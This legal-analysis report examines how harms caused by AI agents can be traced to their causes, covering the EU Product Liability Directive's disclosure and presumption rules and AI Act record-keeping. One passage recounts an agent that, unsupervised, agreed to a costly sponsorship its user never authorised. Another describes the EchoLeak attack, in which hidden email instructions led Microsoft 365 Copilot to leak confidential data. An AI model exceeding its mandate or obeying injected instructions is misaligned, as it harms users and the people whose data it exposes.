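# What records AI developers should keep so that harms can be traced to their causes

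## What must be shown to trace a harm to an AI system

Under liability law, a person who wants compensation for an injury has to show what caused it. When the suspected cause is an AI system, most of the proof is in computer records of which version of the software was running, what input it received, and what it did. The companies that build and run the system create those records and usually decide how long to keep them.

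AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps by calling tools such as browsers, databases or payment services, make it harder to prove what caused a harm. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, contrasts them with a chatbot that drafts an email, where the causal chain is short because the user typed a request, the model produced text, and the user chose whether to send it. An agent told to book the cheapest flight may compare airlines, enter the card details and buy the ticket without anyone watching. Yao recounts how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Visa and OpenAI have announced a partnership on personal agents that buy things for their users, and Schneier (2026), in *AI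 and Liability*, asks whether Visa will take responsibility for a purchase the customer never wanted.

### What a claimant has to prove

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a claimant must prove damage, a defect in the product, and a causal link between the two. The Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

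Damage here means death, personal injury (including medically recognised harm to psychological health), harm to property, or the loss of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes. Financial loss alone does not count, so someone in Heyneman's position in Europe would have to sue under another law. A product is defective when it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

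Other claims depend on whether the defendant was careless. In English negligence law, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused the harm through that breach. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, notes that the usual standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. The claimant must prove causation whether the claim rests on a defect or on fault, and with AI this is often the hardest part.

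Take an invented case. A woman with a severe peanut allergy uses a food-delivery company's app. The app contains an agent, which runs on a language model from a different company. One evening she asks the agent to order dinner. It chooses a noodle dish from a nearby restaurant, the dish contains peanuts, and she ends up in hospital. The hospital's notes prove the damage. Four explanations fit the rest of the facts:

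- The company that trained the model updated it the night before, and the new version pays less attention to allergies.
- The restaurant's website carried an out-of-date allergen page, which listed the dish as free of peanuts.
- The scaffolding, meaning the ordinary software that assembles the model's inputs and connects it to tools, cut the allergy note from a prompt that had grown too long.
- The user never entered her allergy in the app.

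Courts use the but-for test to sort possible explanations of a harm. *Causation and Tort Liability* (Shavell, 1996) states that an act caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred without the act. Suppose an AI system's scaffolding cut a woman's allergy note, and the model then ordered noodles that put her in hospital. If the model would have ordered the noodles even with the note, cutting it was a mistake, but under this test it was not a cause of the harm.

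Without records, a claimant may be unable to prove what caused the harm. Suppose exactly one of the four explanations is true and the evidence favours none of them. Each then has a one-in-four chance of being true, so a court that requires "more likely than not" must reject them all. Even the two explanations that lie inside the product, the update and the scaffolding, have a combined chance of only one in two, which falls short. By default, a claimant who cannot tell the causes apart loses, though the Directive has presumptions that ease the burden of proof in some cases.

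The but-for test is also known to fail when either of two errors would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose the scaffolding cut the note and the restaurant's page was also wrong. If only the note were restored, the agent would still order the dish because the page lists no peanuts. If only the page were corrected, the agent would still order it because, without the note, it has no reason to avoid peanuts. Neither error therefore passes the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* reports that Anglo-American courts impose liability anyway when each of two culpable acts would have sufficed, though they mostly refuse when both are failures to act. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, English law also has a doctrine of "material contribution to damage" for several wrongdoers who each add to a harm that would have happened in any event. To invoke either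 rule, the claimant first has to know that there were two errors.

Proving factual causation may not be enough, because the harm must also have been reasonably foreseeable, and an independent later event can break the chain of causation. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can establish. The makers could argue that they could not have foreseen the injury because the robot had never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests. But negligence law does not require anyone to foresee exactly how an injury will happen, and a machine that shares a floor with a small child plainly might hurt the child. On that reasoning, foreseeability seems less of an obstacle than establishing why the system did what it did.

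The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-sponsored expert group, reached a similar view in July 2026. Its legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, sees no particular difficulty in applying the but-for test to AI, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. The taskforce also warned, the Law Gazette reports, that "liability gaps" may appear over proving causation when autonomous systems make the decisions. The two positions are compatible because the legal rule is clear enough, but a claimant may lack the facts needed to apply it.

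### Who holds the evidence

Nobody can sue an AI system, because it has no legal personality. Schneier recalls that Air Canada argued its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions, and lost. A person or company must be held responsible instead, and with an AI product there are usually several candidates. The Law Commission counts seven steps in a typical supply chain, from collecting training data to monitoring the finished system, and a different firm may carry out each one.

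Four roles matter most for tracing a harm. The developer trains the model or builds the AI system, and is called the provider in the EU's AI Act and the manufacturer in product liability law. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, often inside its own product, as the delivery company does here. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that one chain may include several deployers, working in sequence or in parallel. Tool owners run the outside services that the agent consults or operates, such as the restaurant's website. The user gives the instructions. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the agent as a "wrapper" that passes requests between an external language-model provider and independent software services.

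These roles can overlap. A deployer that sells an assistant under its own name also counts as a manufacturer under the Directive, and the model inside the assistant can count as a component.

Knowledge is divided along the same lines. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone has connected the model to particular tools. The records are divided too. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an AI system as a stack of layers, from the computing hardware to the records of the system's conduct, with different participants holding rights in different layers. In the peanut case, the developer knows what it changed the night before but may not know that an allergy note went missing. The delivery company can look up the prompt but probably cannot see how the new model differs from the old one. Only the restaurant knows when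 it last revised its allergen page.

The European Union's Directive makes part of this easier for the injured person. Where the maker of a product and the maker of a defective component are both liable, she can claim the whole sum from either. A third party's contribution, such as the restaurant's stale page, does not reduce what the maker of a defective product owes her. Her own fault can, so it matters whether she entered the allergy. The component maker is not liable, however, if it proves that the defect came from the design of the larger product. The developer therefore has good reason to show that the delivery company's scaffolding cut the note, and the delivery company has good reason to blame the update. Under California's AB 316, Yao notes, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot use the system's autonomy as a standalone defence. No legal regime yet divides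 liability among everyone in the chain, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

The injured person has only the chat on her phone, an order confirmation and what is left of the noodles. The Directive's preamble acknowledges that claimants are often at a significant disadvantage in getting and understanding information about how a product works. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examines 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. It finds monitoring traces clearly visible in 37 of them, but a way for people to contest an action clearly visible in only one. The count covers only public material and cannot rule out undisclosed procedures, but it fits the paper's broader point that an operator can hold a complete technical trace while the person affected has no notice, no identifier for the action and no route to a correction.

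Outside specialists also struggle to identify causes without the developer's records. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) tried to diagnose EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. Microsoft fixed it, and public advisories describe the attack. But the researchers could not tell from those advisories whether the assistant had mistaken the hidden commands for a trusted request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. They lacked the assistant's logs, its reasoning traces and the change history of its defences, all of which Microsoft holds.

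### Three questions to settle from records

An investigator tracing a harm to an AI system has three separate questions to answer. Each requires a different kind of record, so a single log file is not enough.

An investigator needs to establish exactly which system acted. The model, its standing instructions and the scaffolding can each change on different days, so the app's name isn't enough to identify the system. The investigator needs version records, ideally with a hash for each file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if any bit of the file does. A change log shows what differed from the previous version. Training-data provenance, the record of where training data came from and which model it went into, helps the investigator examine what the model learned.

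An investigator needs an activity log to establish what happened at each step. The log is a time-stamped record of what went into and came out of each part of the system during one use. The investigator uses it to reconstruct the trajectory, the ordered sequence of steps that ended with the noodles being delivered.

Tracing a harm to its cause requires showing what would have happened if one element had been different. Logs cannot show this because they record only what did happen. For example, a flawless log can establish that the allergy note was missing from the prompt, but not that including it would have kept the woman out of hospital. Someone has to rerun the recorded trajectory with that element changed, which is known as replay. This requires the same model version and settings, along with saved copies of whatever the tools returned. Courts must answer the same question under the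 but-for test, so the records they most need are also the ones that ordinary logging is most likely to miss.

For the peanut case, one record puts each explanation to a first test.

| Possible cause | Whose doing | Record that tests it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model update the night before | Developer | Version record of the model that handled the order | Whether the new version was in use for this order |
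| Out-of-date allergen page | Restaurant | Saved copy of the page as the agent received it | Whether it listed peanuts at that moment |
| Allergy note cut from the prompt | Deployer | Full text of the prompt that reached the model | Whether the note was still there |
| Allergy never entered | User | Time-stamped history of her profile | Whether an allergy entry existed before the order |

These records can rule out a cause more easily than they can establish one. If the old model handled the order, the update can be ruled out. If the new model handled it, the update remains a possible cause, and only replaying the order on the old version can indicate whether the update made a difference. The copy of the allergen page has to come from the agent's side or from an archive, since the restaurant may have corrected its site by morning. The history of the woman's profile is the only record that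 could show she was not at fault, and it is held by the company she would be suing.

Ezell and colleagues offer a broader scheme for sorting such causes. System factors are design and development choices that stay the same from one use to the next. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information involved in a particular use. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act, though the term doesn't imply a human-like mind. In this case, the update and the scaffolding are system factors, and the outdated page and missing profile entry are contextual factors. A cognitive error is the most immediate cause of the injury and generally results from one of the other two kinds of factor. If the agent had received both the allergy note and an accurate page but still ordered the noodles, that would be a cognitive error, and the previous night's update would be an obvious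 possible cause.

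## Disclosure and presumptions in the EU Product Liability Directive

The woman in the peanut case has to prove her claim, but two companies and a restaurant hold most of the evidence. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), commonly called the Product Liability Directive, lets the court make the defendant hand over evidence if she sues. Lawyers call this disclosure. In some situations the court must also apply a rebuttable presumption, treating a fact as true once another fact is clear, unless the defendant disproves it.

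The directive's binding rules are in its numbered articles. The numbered recitals before them explain the legislators' reasons. Judges use the recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals don't create duties themselves.

### Which claims the Directive covers

Software is a product under the Directive however it reaches the user, whether as an app on a phone or a model on a distant server. This holds whether or not the user pays, as long as the supplier acts commercially. Recital 13 excludes information, such as the content of e-books and other digital files. The restaurant's out-of-date allergen page is information, so it cannot itself be a defective product, but the noodles can be, because food is a movable item and a product's labelling and presentation count in judging its safety.

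The delivery company may also be responsible for the page. A digital service counts as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer has consented to the connection. Recital 17's example is live traffic data in a navigation system. An allergen feed that restaurants supply under contract with the delivery company seems much like this traffic data. If the agent found the page on the open web, the company is probably not responsible for it, because under recital 18 a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible.

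Only natural persons can claim, though an insurer that has compensated someone may take over that person's claim. Under recital 24, pure financial loss, privacy breaches and discrimination do not create liability on their own. A woman rejected by a hiring tool because of her sex would therefore need to use another law, even if the tool's logs were complete. Someone who loses family photos can claim the cost of restoring them, unless a free backup exists.

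Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. The exemption does not cover a company that builds a free and open-source model into a paid product. That company is liable for the model's defects, and no other manufacturer shares that liability. Because no one else is likely to keep version records for it, the company needs its own record of which files it downloaded and what it changed.

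Products that reached the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 directive, which has no disclosure rule and no comparable presumptions. According to the German federal government's bill to implement the new Directive, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), an ordinary update does not bring older software under the new rules, but a substantial modification does, because the law then treats the result as a new product. Where product-safety law has no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or raises the level of risk.

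If the delivery app launched in 2025, the woman's ability to claim under the new rules could depend on whether the model update the night before her order was a substantial modification. To decide, a court would need the original risk assessment and a record of what the update changed. Her claim against the developer would be simpler if the new model counts as a separate product, first released after the deadline.

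### How a claimant gets the evidence

Under Article 9, a claimant can request disclosure once she has gone to court and presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The German government expects that a coherent account will usually suffice if concrete indications give it some probability. It bases this on a 2023 German judgment about compensation for victims of cartels. In the woman's case, the chat, the order confirmation and the hospital notes ought to be enough, and she does not have to know which of the four explanations is right.

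The defendant must then disclose the relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". Recital 42 extends this to documents the defendant must create by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. The EU's Court of Justice had reached the same result for cartel cases in *PACCAR* (2022), which the Bundesregierung cites. This matters for AI products because few companies store the history of one order in one place. The prompt may be in a database, the model version in a release log, and a copy of the allergen page in a cache. A court could order the delivery company to assemble all of it into a timeline. If the cost and effort are proportionate, the court could also require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, so the company could not simply send gigabytes of raw logs.

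It is doubtful that recital 42 covers having the company rerun the order with the allergy note restored, because that experiment would produce new evidence rather than compile existing evidence. The woman may need an independent expert to run it, and the expert would need access to the same version of the model.

Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and should avoid non-specific searches (recital 42). They must also consider confidential information and trade secrets, and can take special measures to protect them. A request for the records of one order should be easy to justify, but a request for every conversation in which the agent discussed allergies would be much harder. Defendants can also request evidence if they show that they need it. For example, the delivery company might request the chat on the woman's phone to see what she told the agent.

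Article 9 applies only to the parties to the lawsuit. Recital 43 leaves it to national law to govern disclosure by third parties, pre-trial procedure and how specific a request must be. If the woman sues only the delivery company, the Directive gives her no way to obtain the developer's version records. She therefore has good reason to sue both companies.

### What a court must presume

Article 10 contains five presumptions that ease the claimant's burden of proof, and the defendant has the right to rebut each one.

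| Article | Trigger | What the court presumes | How a defendant could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(a) | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires | Defect | Other evidence that the product was as safe as the public may expect |
| 10(2)(b) | The claimant shows that the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | Proof that the product met the requirement, or that the requirement serves another purpose |
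| 10(2)(c) | The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect | Logs showing that the product worked properly and something else went wrong |
| 10(3) | The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | Evidence, such as a replay, that the harm would have happened anyway |
| 10(4) | Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Evidence that proof is feasible, or that another cause is more probable |

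If a company withholds its logs, the court presumes that the product was defective, but the claimant still has to show that the defect caused her injury. To do so, she can use ordinary evidence or the presumptions in Article 10(3) or 10(4).

Article 10(3) is awkward to apply when the court presumes a defect because the defendant refused to disclose evidence. The court has to compare the damage with a particular defect, but nobody has identified one. The claimant would be wise to allege a specific defect, for example that the app orders food containing allergens the user has reported. An allergic reaction is plainly typical of that defect. Article 10(3) also applies only once the defect "has been established", and no court has yet had to decide whether a presumed defect meets that condition. It probably does, since an unrebutted presumption is meant to take the place of proof.

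Under recital 47, courts should judge what is typical mainly by looking at similar cases. Claimants will therefore want reports of other users' incidents, but a court may find such a broad request disproportionate. The German government also reads the presumption of a causal link as covering only the injury itself. On that reading, a claimant who lost six weeks' wages must prove that loss in the usual way, because the manufacturer has no better information about it than she does.

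The presumption for obvious malfunctions is meant for cases where nobody seriously disputes the defect, such as when a glass bottle explodes in normal use. An agent that orders a dish marked "contains peanuts" for a user with a recorded peanut allergy might qualify. If the restaurant's page listed no peanuts, the malfunction would not be obvious. The claimant would need the log to show which happened, so this presumption is of little use to someone who has no records.

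Article 10(4) is likely to be the most important presumption in AI cases. Recital 48's examples of complexity include machine learning and a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant has to argue that her difficulties are excessive, but she does not have to prove it or explain which characteristics of the AI system make the causal link hard to establish. She does have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the defendant may contest every element, including whether her difficulties are excessive.

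The Directive does not define "likely". The German government treats Article 10(4) as lowering the standard of proof, so that a German claimant has to show only probability instead of the full proof normally required. In countries where "more likely than not" is already the usual standard, Article 10(4) may help claimants only a little, unless courts accept something less.

In the peanut case, a single record could decide whether the claimant meets this standard. If the four explanations are equally probable, the two that lie inside the app have a combined chance of one in two, which is hard to call likely. A screenshot showing that the woman entered her allergy a month earlier would eliminate one explanation outside the app. If the other three remained equally probable, the chance that the app was defective would rise to two in three. A court could then presume both the defect and the causal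 link against the delivery company, which is liable for the model in its app as well as for its own scaffolding. Her claim against the developer alone would be weaker, because the chance that the model was defective would be only one in three.

Recital 30 allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. Everyone using a given model version has the same files, so a version could plausibly count as a series, and matching hashes would show that two users had the same version. This part of the recital follows a discussion of medical devices, and it is unclear whether courts will apply it to software.

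### Which defences depend on the company's own records

Article 11 lists facts that free a company from liability if the company proves them. A developer that has discarded its records may be unable to prove them.

A manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. This defence is mostly unavailable to AI companies, because it does not apply to defects in software or updates that remain within the manufacturer's control. A developer that runs its model on its own servers and can update it at any time keeps that control. A developer that sold a fixed copy it cannot update might still use the defence, but it would need a hash of the file it delivered to show that the customer's copy has since changed.

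The development-risk defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was within the manufacturer's control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer cannot rely on its own staff's ignorance of the problem. Dated test results can show that the best available methods failed to reveal the defect. A published paper describing the same failure would probably defeat the defence. Member States may exclude the defence for certain kinds of product.

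As the maker of a component, the developer in the peanut case can blame the app's design or the instructions it received, but it would have to prove that the delivery company's scaffolding cut the allergy note. The best evidence is the prompt as the model received it. If both companies delete prompts after a month, neither can show where the note went missing. If the court presumes that both the model and the app were defective, the woman may be able to recover the whole sum from either company.

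Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control legally becomes its manufacturer. A deployer that retrains a model in this way can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not change, so it needs a record of its changes. The delivery company would also want the history of the woman's profile, to show any fault on her part.

Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective merely because a better version, including an update, came out later. So a developer that fixes the model after the incident and records the fix has not admitted that the old version was defective, which removes a possible reason for not documenting repairs. A court may still consider the change log along with other evidence.

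### What happens if the log was never made or no longer exists

Suppose the court orders the delivery company to disclose the prompt, and the company truthfully replies that it deletes all prompts after 30 days. The wording of Article 9 favours the company, which has to disclose evidence at its disposal and no longer has the prompt. The duty to compile new documents does not help the claimant either, since recital 42 refers to compiling "the available evidence".

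The presumption in Article 10(2)(a) does not arise unless the defendant had a duty to disclose evidence and failed to do so. The German bill is more explicit. Its section 20 requires that the defendant withheld relevant evidence in breach of a court order, which a court can issue under section 19 only after the claimant has sued. A company that never recorded the prompt, or lawfully deleted it before the lawsuit, therefore appears to be safe from this presumption, but one that deletes the prompt after receiving the order is not, because it had the evidence when the duty arose.

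Evidence is most at risk between the injury and the order. The woman might complain to customer service the next morning, spend three months recovering and looking for a lawyer, and only then sue. The Directive does not require the company to suspend its 30-day deletion when it receives her complaint.

Recital 46 makes an exception for products that the law requires to have the means to log their operation. If such a product lacks them, the court should presume that it is defective. This presumption has three limits. First, the law must require logging, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems, which probably do not include an agent that orders dinner. Second, the recital concerns a product that cannot log, not one whose logs somebody later deleted. Third, the recital explains Article 10(2)(b), so the logging requirement must be meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred. A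 company could argue that a log only records injuries and does not prevent them. That argument seems weak, because the recital expressly includes missing logging functions, but a defendant with a lot at stake will probably make it.

Recital 43 leaves sanctions for breaching a disclosure duty to national law. Member States also have their own rules on parties who destroy evidence, which in Germany are called frustrated proof (*Beweisvereitelung*). Under section 444 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, if a party destroys a document to keep its opponent from using it, the court may accept what the opponent says about its contents. German courts have extended the principle to other evidence and to negligence, but they require the party to be at fault both for destroying the item and for disregarding its value as evidence in a present or future case.

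A routine deletion before anyone complained would probably not meet that test, but deleting the prompt might meet it if the woman had already written to identify the order and ask for its records. An injured person should therefore write to every company involved within days, without waiting to decide whether to sue. She can also request a copy of her personal data under EU data-protection law, which the Directive does not affect.

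If the records are gone and nobody is to blame, the woman can still invoke Article 10(4). It covers excessive difficulties "in particular" when they result from technical or scientific complexity, so other causes can count, and a missing log is plausibly one. The company might object that Article 10(4) applies only "despite the disclosure of evidence" and that no disclosure took place. That reading would leave claimants worst off where there is least evidence, which is hard to reconcile with the rule's purpose. But the woman would still have to show that a defect is likely, and the deleted prompt could have been her best evidence.

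Under Article 10(2)(a), a company whose log would count against it is therefore better off never having made the log than withholding it. The main reason to make one anyway is that the company may need it to prove its own defences, and this reason is strongest for a company that expects the log to clear it.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive, which dealt with claims based on fault, would have narrowed this gap. Courts could have ordered the providers and users of high-risk AI systems to preserve evidence as well as disclose it. An injured person could have requested disclosure before suing if the company had already refused to provide the evidence. If a defendant disobeyed either kind of order, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

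The proposal would have helped only in some cases. A preservation order protects only records that still exist when the court issues it, so if a claimant applied after 31 days, a log kept for 30 days would already have been deleted. The limit to high-risk systems would probably also have excluded the food-delivery agent.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 22 October 2026, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split in a European Parliament debate on whether to bring such rules back. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes and should treat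 AI the same way. She wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. Kokalari had led Parliament's work on the package that delayed a core part of the Act.

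Each side overlooks part of the existing law. The Product Liability Directive already covers AI systems, just as it covers phone chargers, when they injure people or damage property, so van Sparrentak's comparison supports enforcing the Directive more than passing a new act. Regulators are mainly responsible for enforcing the AI Act, and they can fine a company, but those fines do not compensate the people it injured. A revived proposal could protect people whom the Directive leaves out, such as victims of discrimination or pure financial loss, and add a power to preserve evidence before a lawsuit begins.

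### National law at the deadline

Member States have until 9 December 2026 to pass the national statutes that give the directive effect. In Germany, the Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reported that week that the law had passed. The new law covers apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

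Sections 19 and 20 of the German bill closely follow Articles 9 and 10. The Bundestag's legal affairs committee made a recommendation before the vote, so anyone relying on the exact wording should check the statute as published. Large differences are unlikely, because Article 3 of the Directive forbids national rules that give claimants more or less protection than the Directive does on the matters it regulates.

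Austria is late in transposing the Directive. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that consultation on the draft law ran until 12 November and that the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Januschewsky, who is about to test a self-built app with outside users, thinks the new liability matters more than the AI Act to small businesses that make software. Under settled EU law, a private person cannot rely on a directive directly against a company. Until Austria passes its new statute, claimants there will therefore depend on the existing one, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as the statute's wording allows.

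German business groups objected particularly to the disclosure rules. The DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a position paper from the national chamber of commerce and industry, calls them contrary to fundamental principles of German civil procedure. Parties in German civil cases generally do not have to supply evidence against themselves. The chamber expects that companies will have to prepare elaborate documentation to protect themselves against speculative requests for evidence, and it wants stronger safeguards for trade secrets. The industry federation BDI (2026) fears abusive claims and wants courts to interpret the new rules narrowly.

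The objection about legal tradition is weaker than it sounds, because Germany already has comparable disclosure rules in competition, copyright and patent law, as the German government points out. A claimant also has to make her case plausible before she receives any evidence. Companies have a legitimate interest in confidentiality, but that doesn't answer the claimants' main argument that the manufacturer can know how the product works and the injured person cannot.

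The worry about documentation is better founded, although the law does not strictly require what the DIHK describes. A company that keeps few records will have little to disclose, but it will also have little evidence to rebut a presumption or prove a defence, so a cautious legal department may well conclude that it needs detailed files. Egner and Matheis (2025), in *Offenlegung und Geheimnisschutz*, regard some of the Directive's changes as considerably stricter than the previous law and advise companies to prepare early. In a written statement to the Bundestag, Wagner lists access to evidence among the Directive's innovations and considers all of them open to debate. The Bundestag could do little about such doubts because Germany had to adopt the rules.

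The German government estimated that disclosure would cost businesses in Germany a total of about 26,000 euros a year and state courts about 35,000. It expected no change in companies' other compliance costs. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, objected that the estimate for the courts was far too low. The government had assumed that claimants would request disclosure in only 10 per cent of cases and that each request would take a court 30 minutes. The Bundesrat noted that claimants lose nothing by asking. It also expected the purely technical handling of a request, such as hearing the other side, to take about half an hour before the court spent any time on the decision. It accepted most of the Directive as a sensible update, but asked the government to monitor the effects and seek corrections at EU level, if necessary before the Commission's first evaluation, due in December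 2030.

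## Laws that require AI records to be made and kept

The Product Liability Directive gives companies reasons to keep records but does not require them to. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed of the laws that do require companies to make and keep records, though most of its record-keeping rules apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk.

A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses. *AI Act*, the European Commission's official overview, gives examples that include scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who can get a loan. Annex I lists product-safety laws, such as those for medical devices and lifts. AI that is such a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an outside body has to assess the product before it goes on sale. Neither annex covers ordering dinner, so these rules would help a job applicant rejected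 by a hiring tool more than the woman in the peanut case.

### Documents and logs for high-risk systems

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before releasing the system and to keep it up to date. Under Annex IV, the documentation must include the system's version and how it relates to earlier versions, where the training data came from, test results with dated and signed reports, and the changes made over the system's life. An investigator could use these documents to work out which system acted and how it differed from its predecessor.

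The documents are much less useful for explaining a single decision. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points to the Annex IV requirement to explain "how software components build on or feed into each other". For a hiring tool, this produces a general diagram drawn before anyone applied, which cannot show whether the tool dropped half of one applicant's CV before passing it to the model.

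Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the developer to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, such as an employer using the system. Both must keep the logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". An agent may use services from several companies, and Mahale notes that there may be no single company that holds the whole record.

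Six months is the minimum period for keeping the logs. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, which reproduces the article, the period must suit the system's intended purpose. Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can set a different period. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial-services law already requires.

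Article 18 requires the developer to keep the technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years, while the minimum for logs is six months. If an applicant begins to suspect the hiring tool after eight months, the full description of how it was built would still exist, but the logs of what it did with her application could already be gone. People injured by a product face a similar problem, since the Product Liability Directive generally gives them three years to sue and the logs may be deleted well before then.

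Article 21(2) of the AI Act lets a competent authority obtain the logs by making a reasoned request. Source code is harder to get, because the authority must first show that the documentation and data were not enough. The Act does not give injured people the same access, so they have to rely on court-ordered disclosure. Whether a log still exists by then can depend on the Act's retention duty.

### What a log must contain

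The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that searches for a face in a police database. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the log to record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

Even this list omits the version of the matching software, so a wrongly identified suspect could learn which photograph produced the match but not which model compared the faces. It also covers only inputs that led to a match, so it does not require anyone to keep the image when the system fails to recognise someone.

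For every other high-risk system, Article 12 instead names three purposes for the log: helping to identify risks and substantial modifications, supporting the developer's monitoring after release, and letting the deployer monitor the system in operation. Mahale argues that a company could log enough for all three and still not know which of the system's steps led to a disputed decision. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide also says that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

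Mahale is right that most developers have no list to follow, but the law still limits what they can leave out. A log that shows only when the hiring tool was running could hardly help anyone identify a risk. Because the log must reveal substantial modifications, it probably also has to identify the version in use. The law's wording gives a regulator grounds to reject a log with very little detail, but it does not clearly require the full prompt or a copy of what each tool returned.

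Technical standards could supply the missing detail. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to a European harmonised standard, a developer that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a logging standard in June 2025. Mahale found that the request's whole specification for logging is 32 words long and requires the drafters to "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 12", which is the Act's own provision on logging.

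This circularity matters less if the drafters fill in the detail themselves, which is usually their job. Their draft, prEN 18229-1, was open for formal comment until 20 August 2026. Mahale could not read it because drafts at that stage are not public. Mahale also found no harmonised standard for the AI Act in the Official Journal. The international bodies ISO and IEC have drafted a separate standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, but following it would not create the presumption unless the European bodies adopted it and it was listed in the Official Journal.

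Standards are also voluntary, as the European Commission reminded national governments in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025). The Commission promised guidelines to cover the period before the standards are ready. Until the guidelines or standards appear, developers have to decide for themselves what Article 12 requires.

A complete technical log could still omit what the people around the system did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that recording inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough when people and AI share the work, because many failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. For example, a recruiter may approve 200 rejections in four minutes. The tool's log would record 200 approvals, and only the time spent on each would suggest that nobody read the applications. The paper also argues that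 logs without such information fall short of Article 12. The article's wording doesn't clearly support that, but an investigator would need the information to judge whether human review could have prevented the harm.

### Investigating serious incidents

Article 73 requires the developer of a high-risk system to report serious incidents. These include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73*, an official consolidated text, gives the developer at most 15 days after the developer or deployer learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

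After reporting, the developer must investigate without delay. Article 73(6) requires it to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. For example, if a hiring tool has rejected every applicant over 50, a developer that retrains the model to find out why, without keeping the old version, could destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

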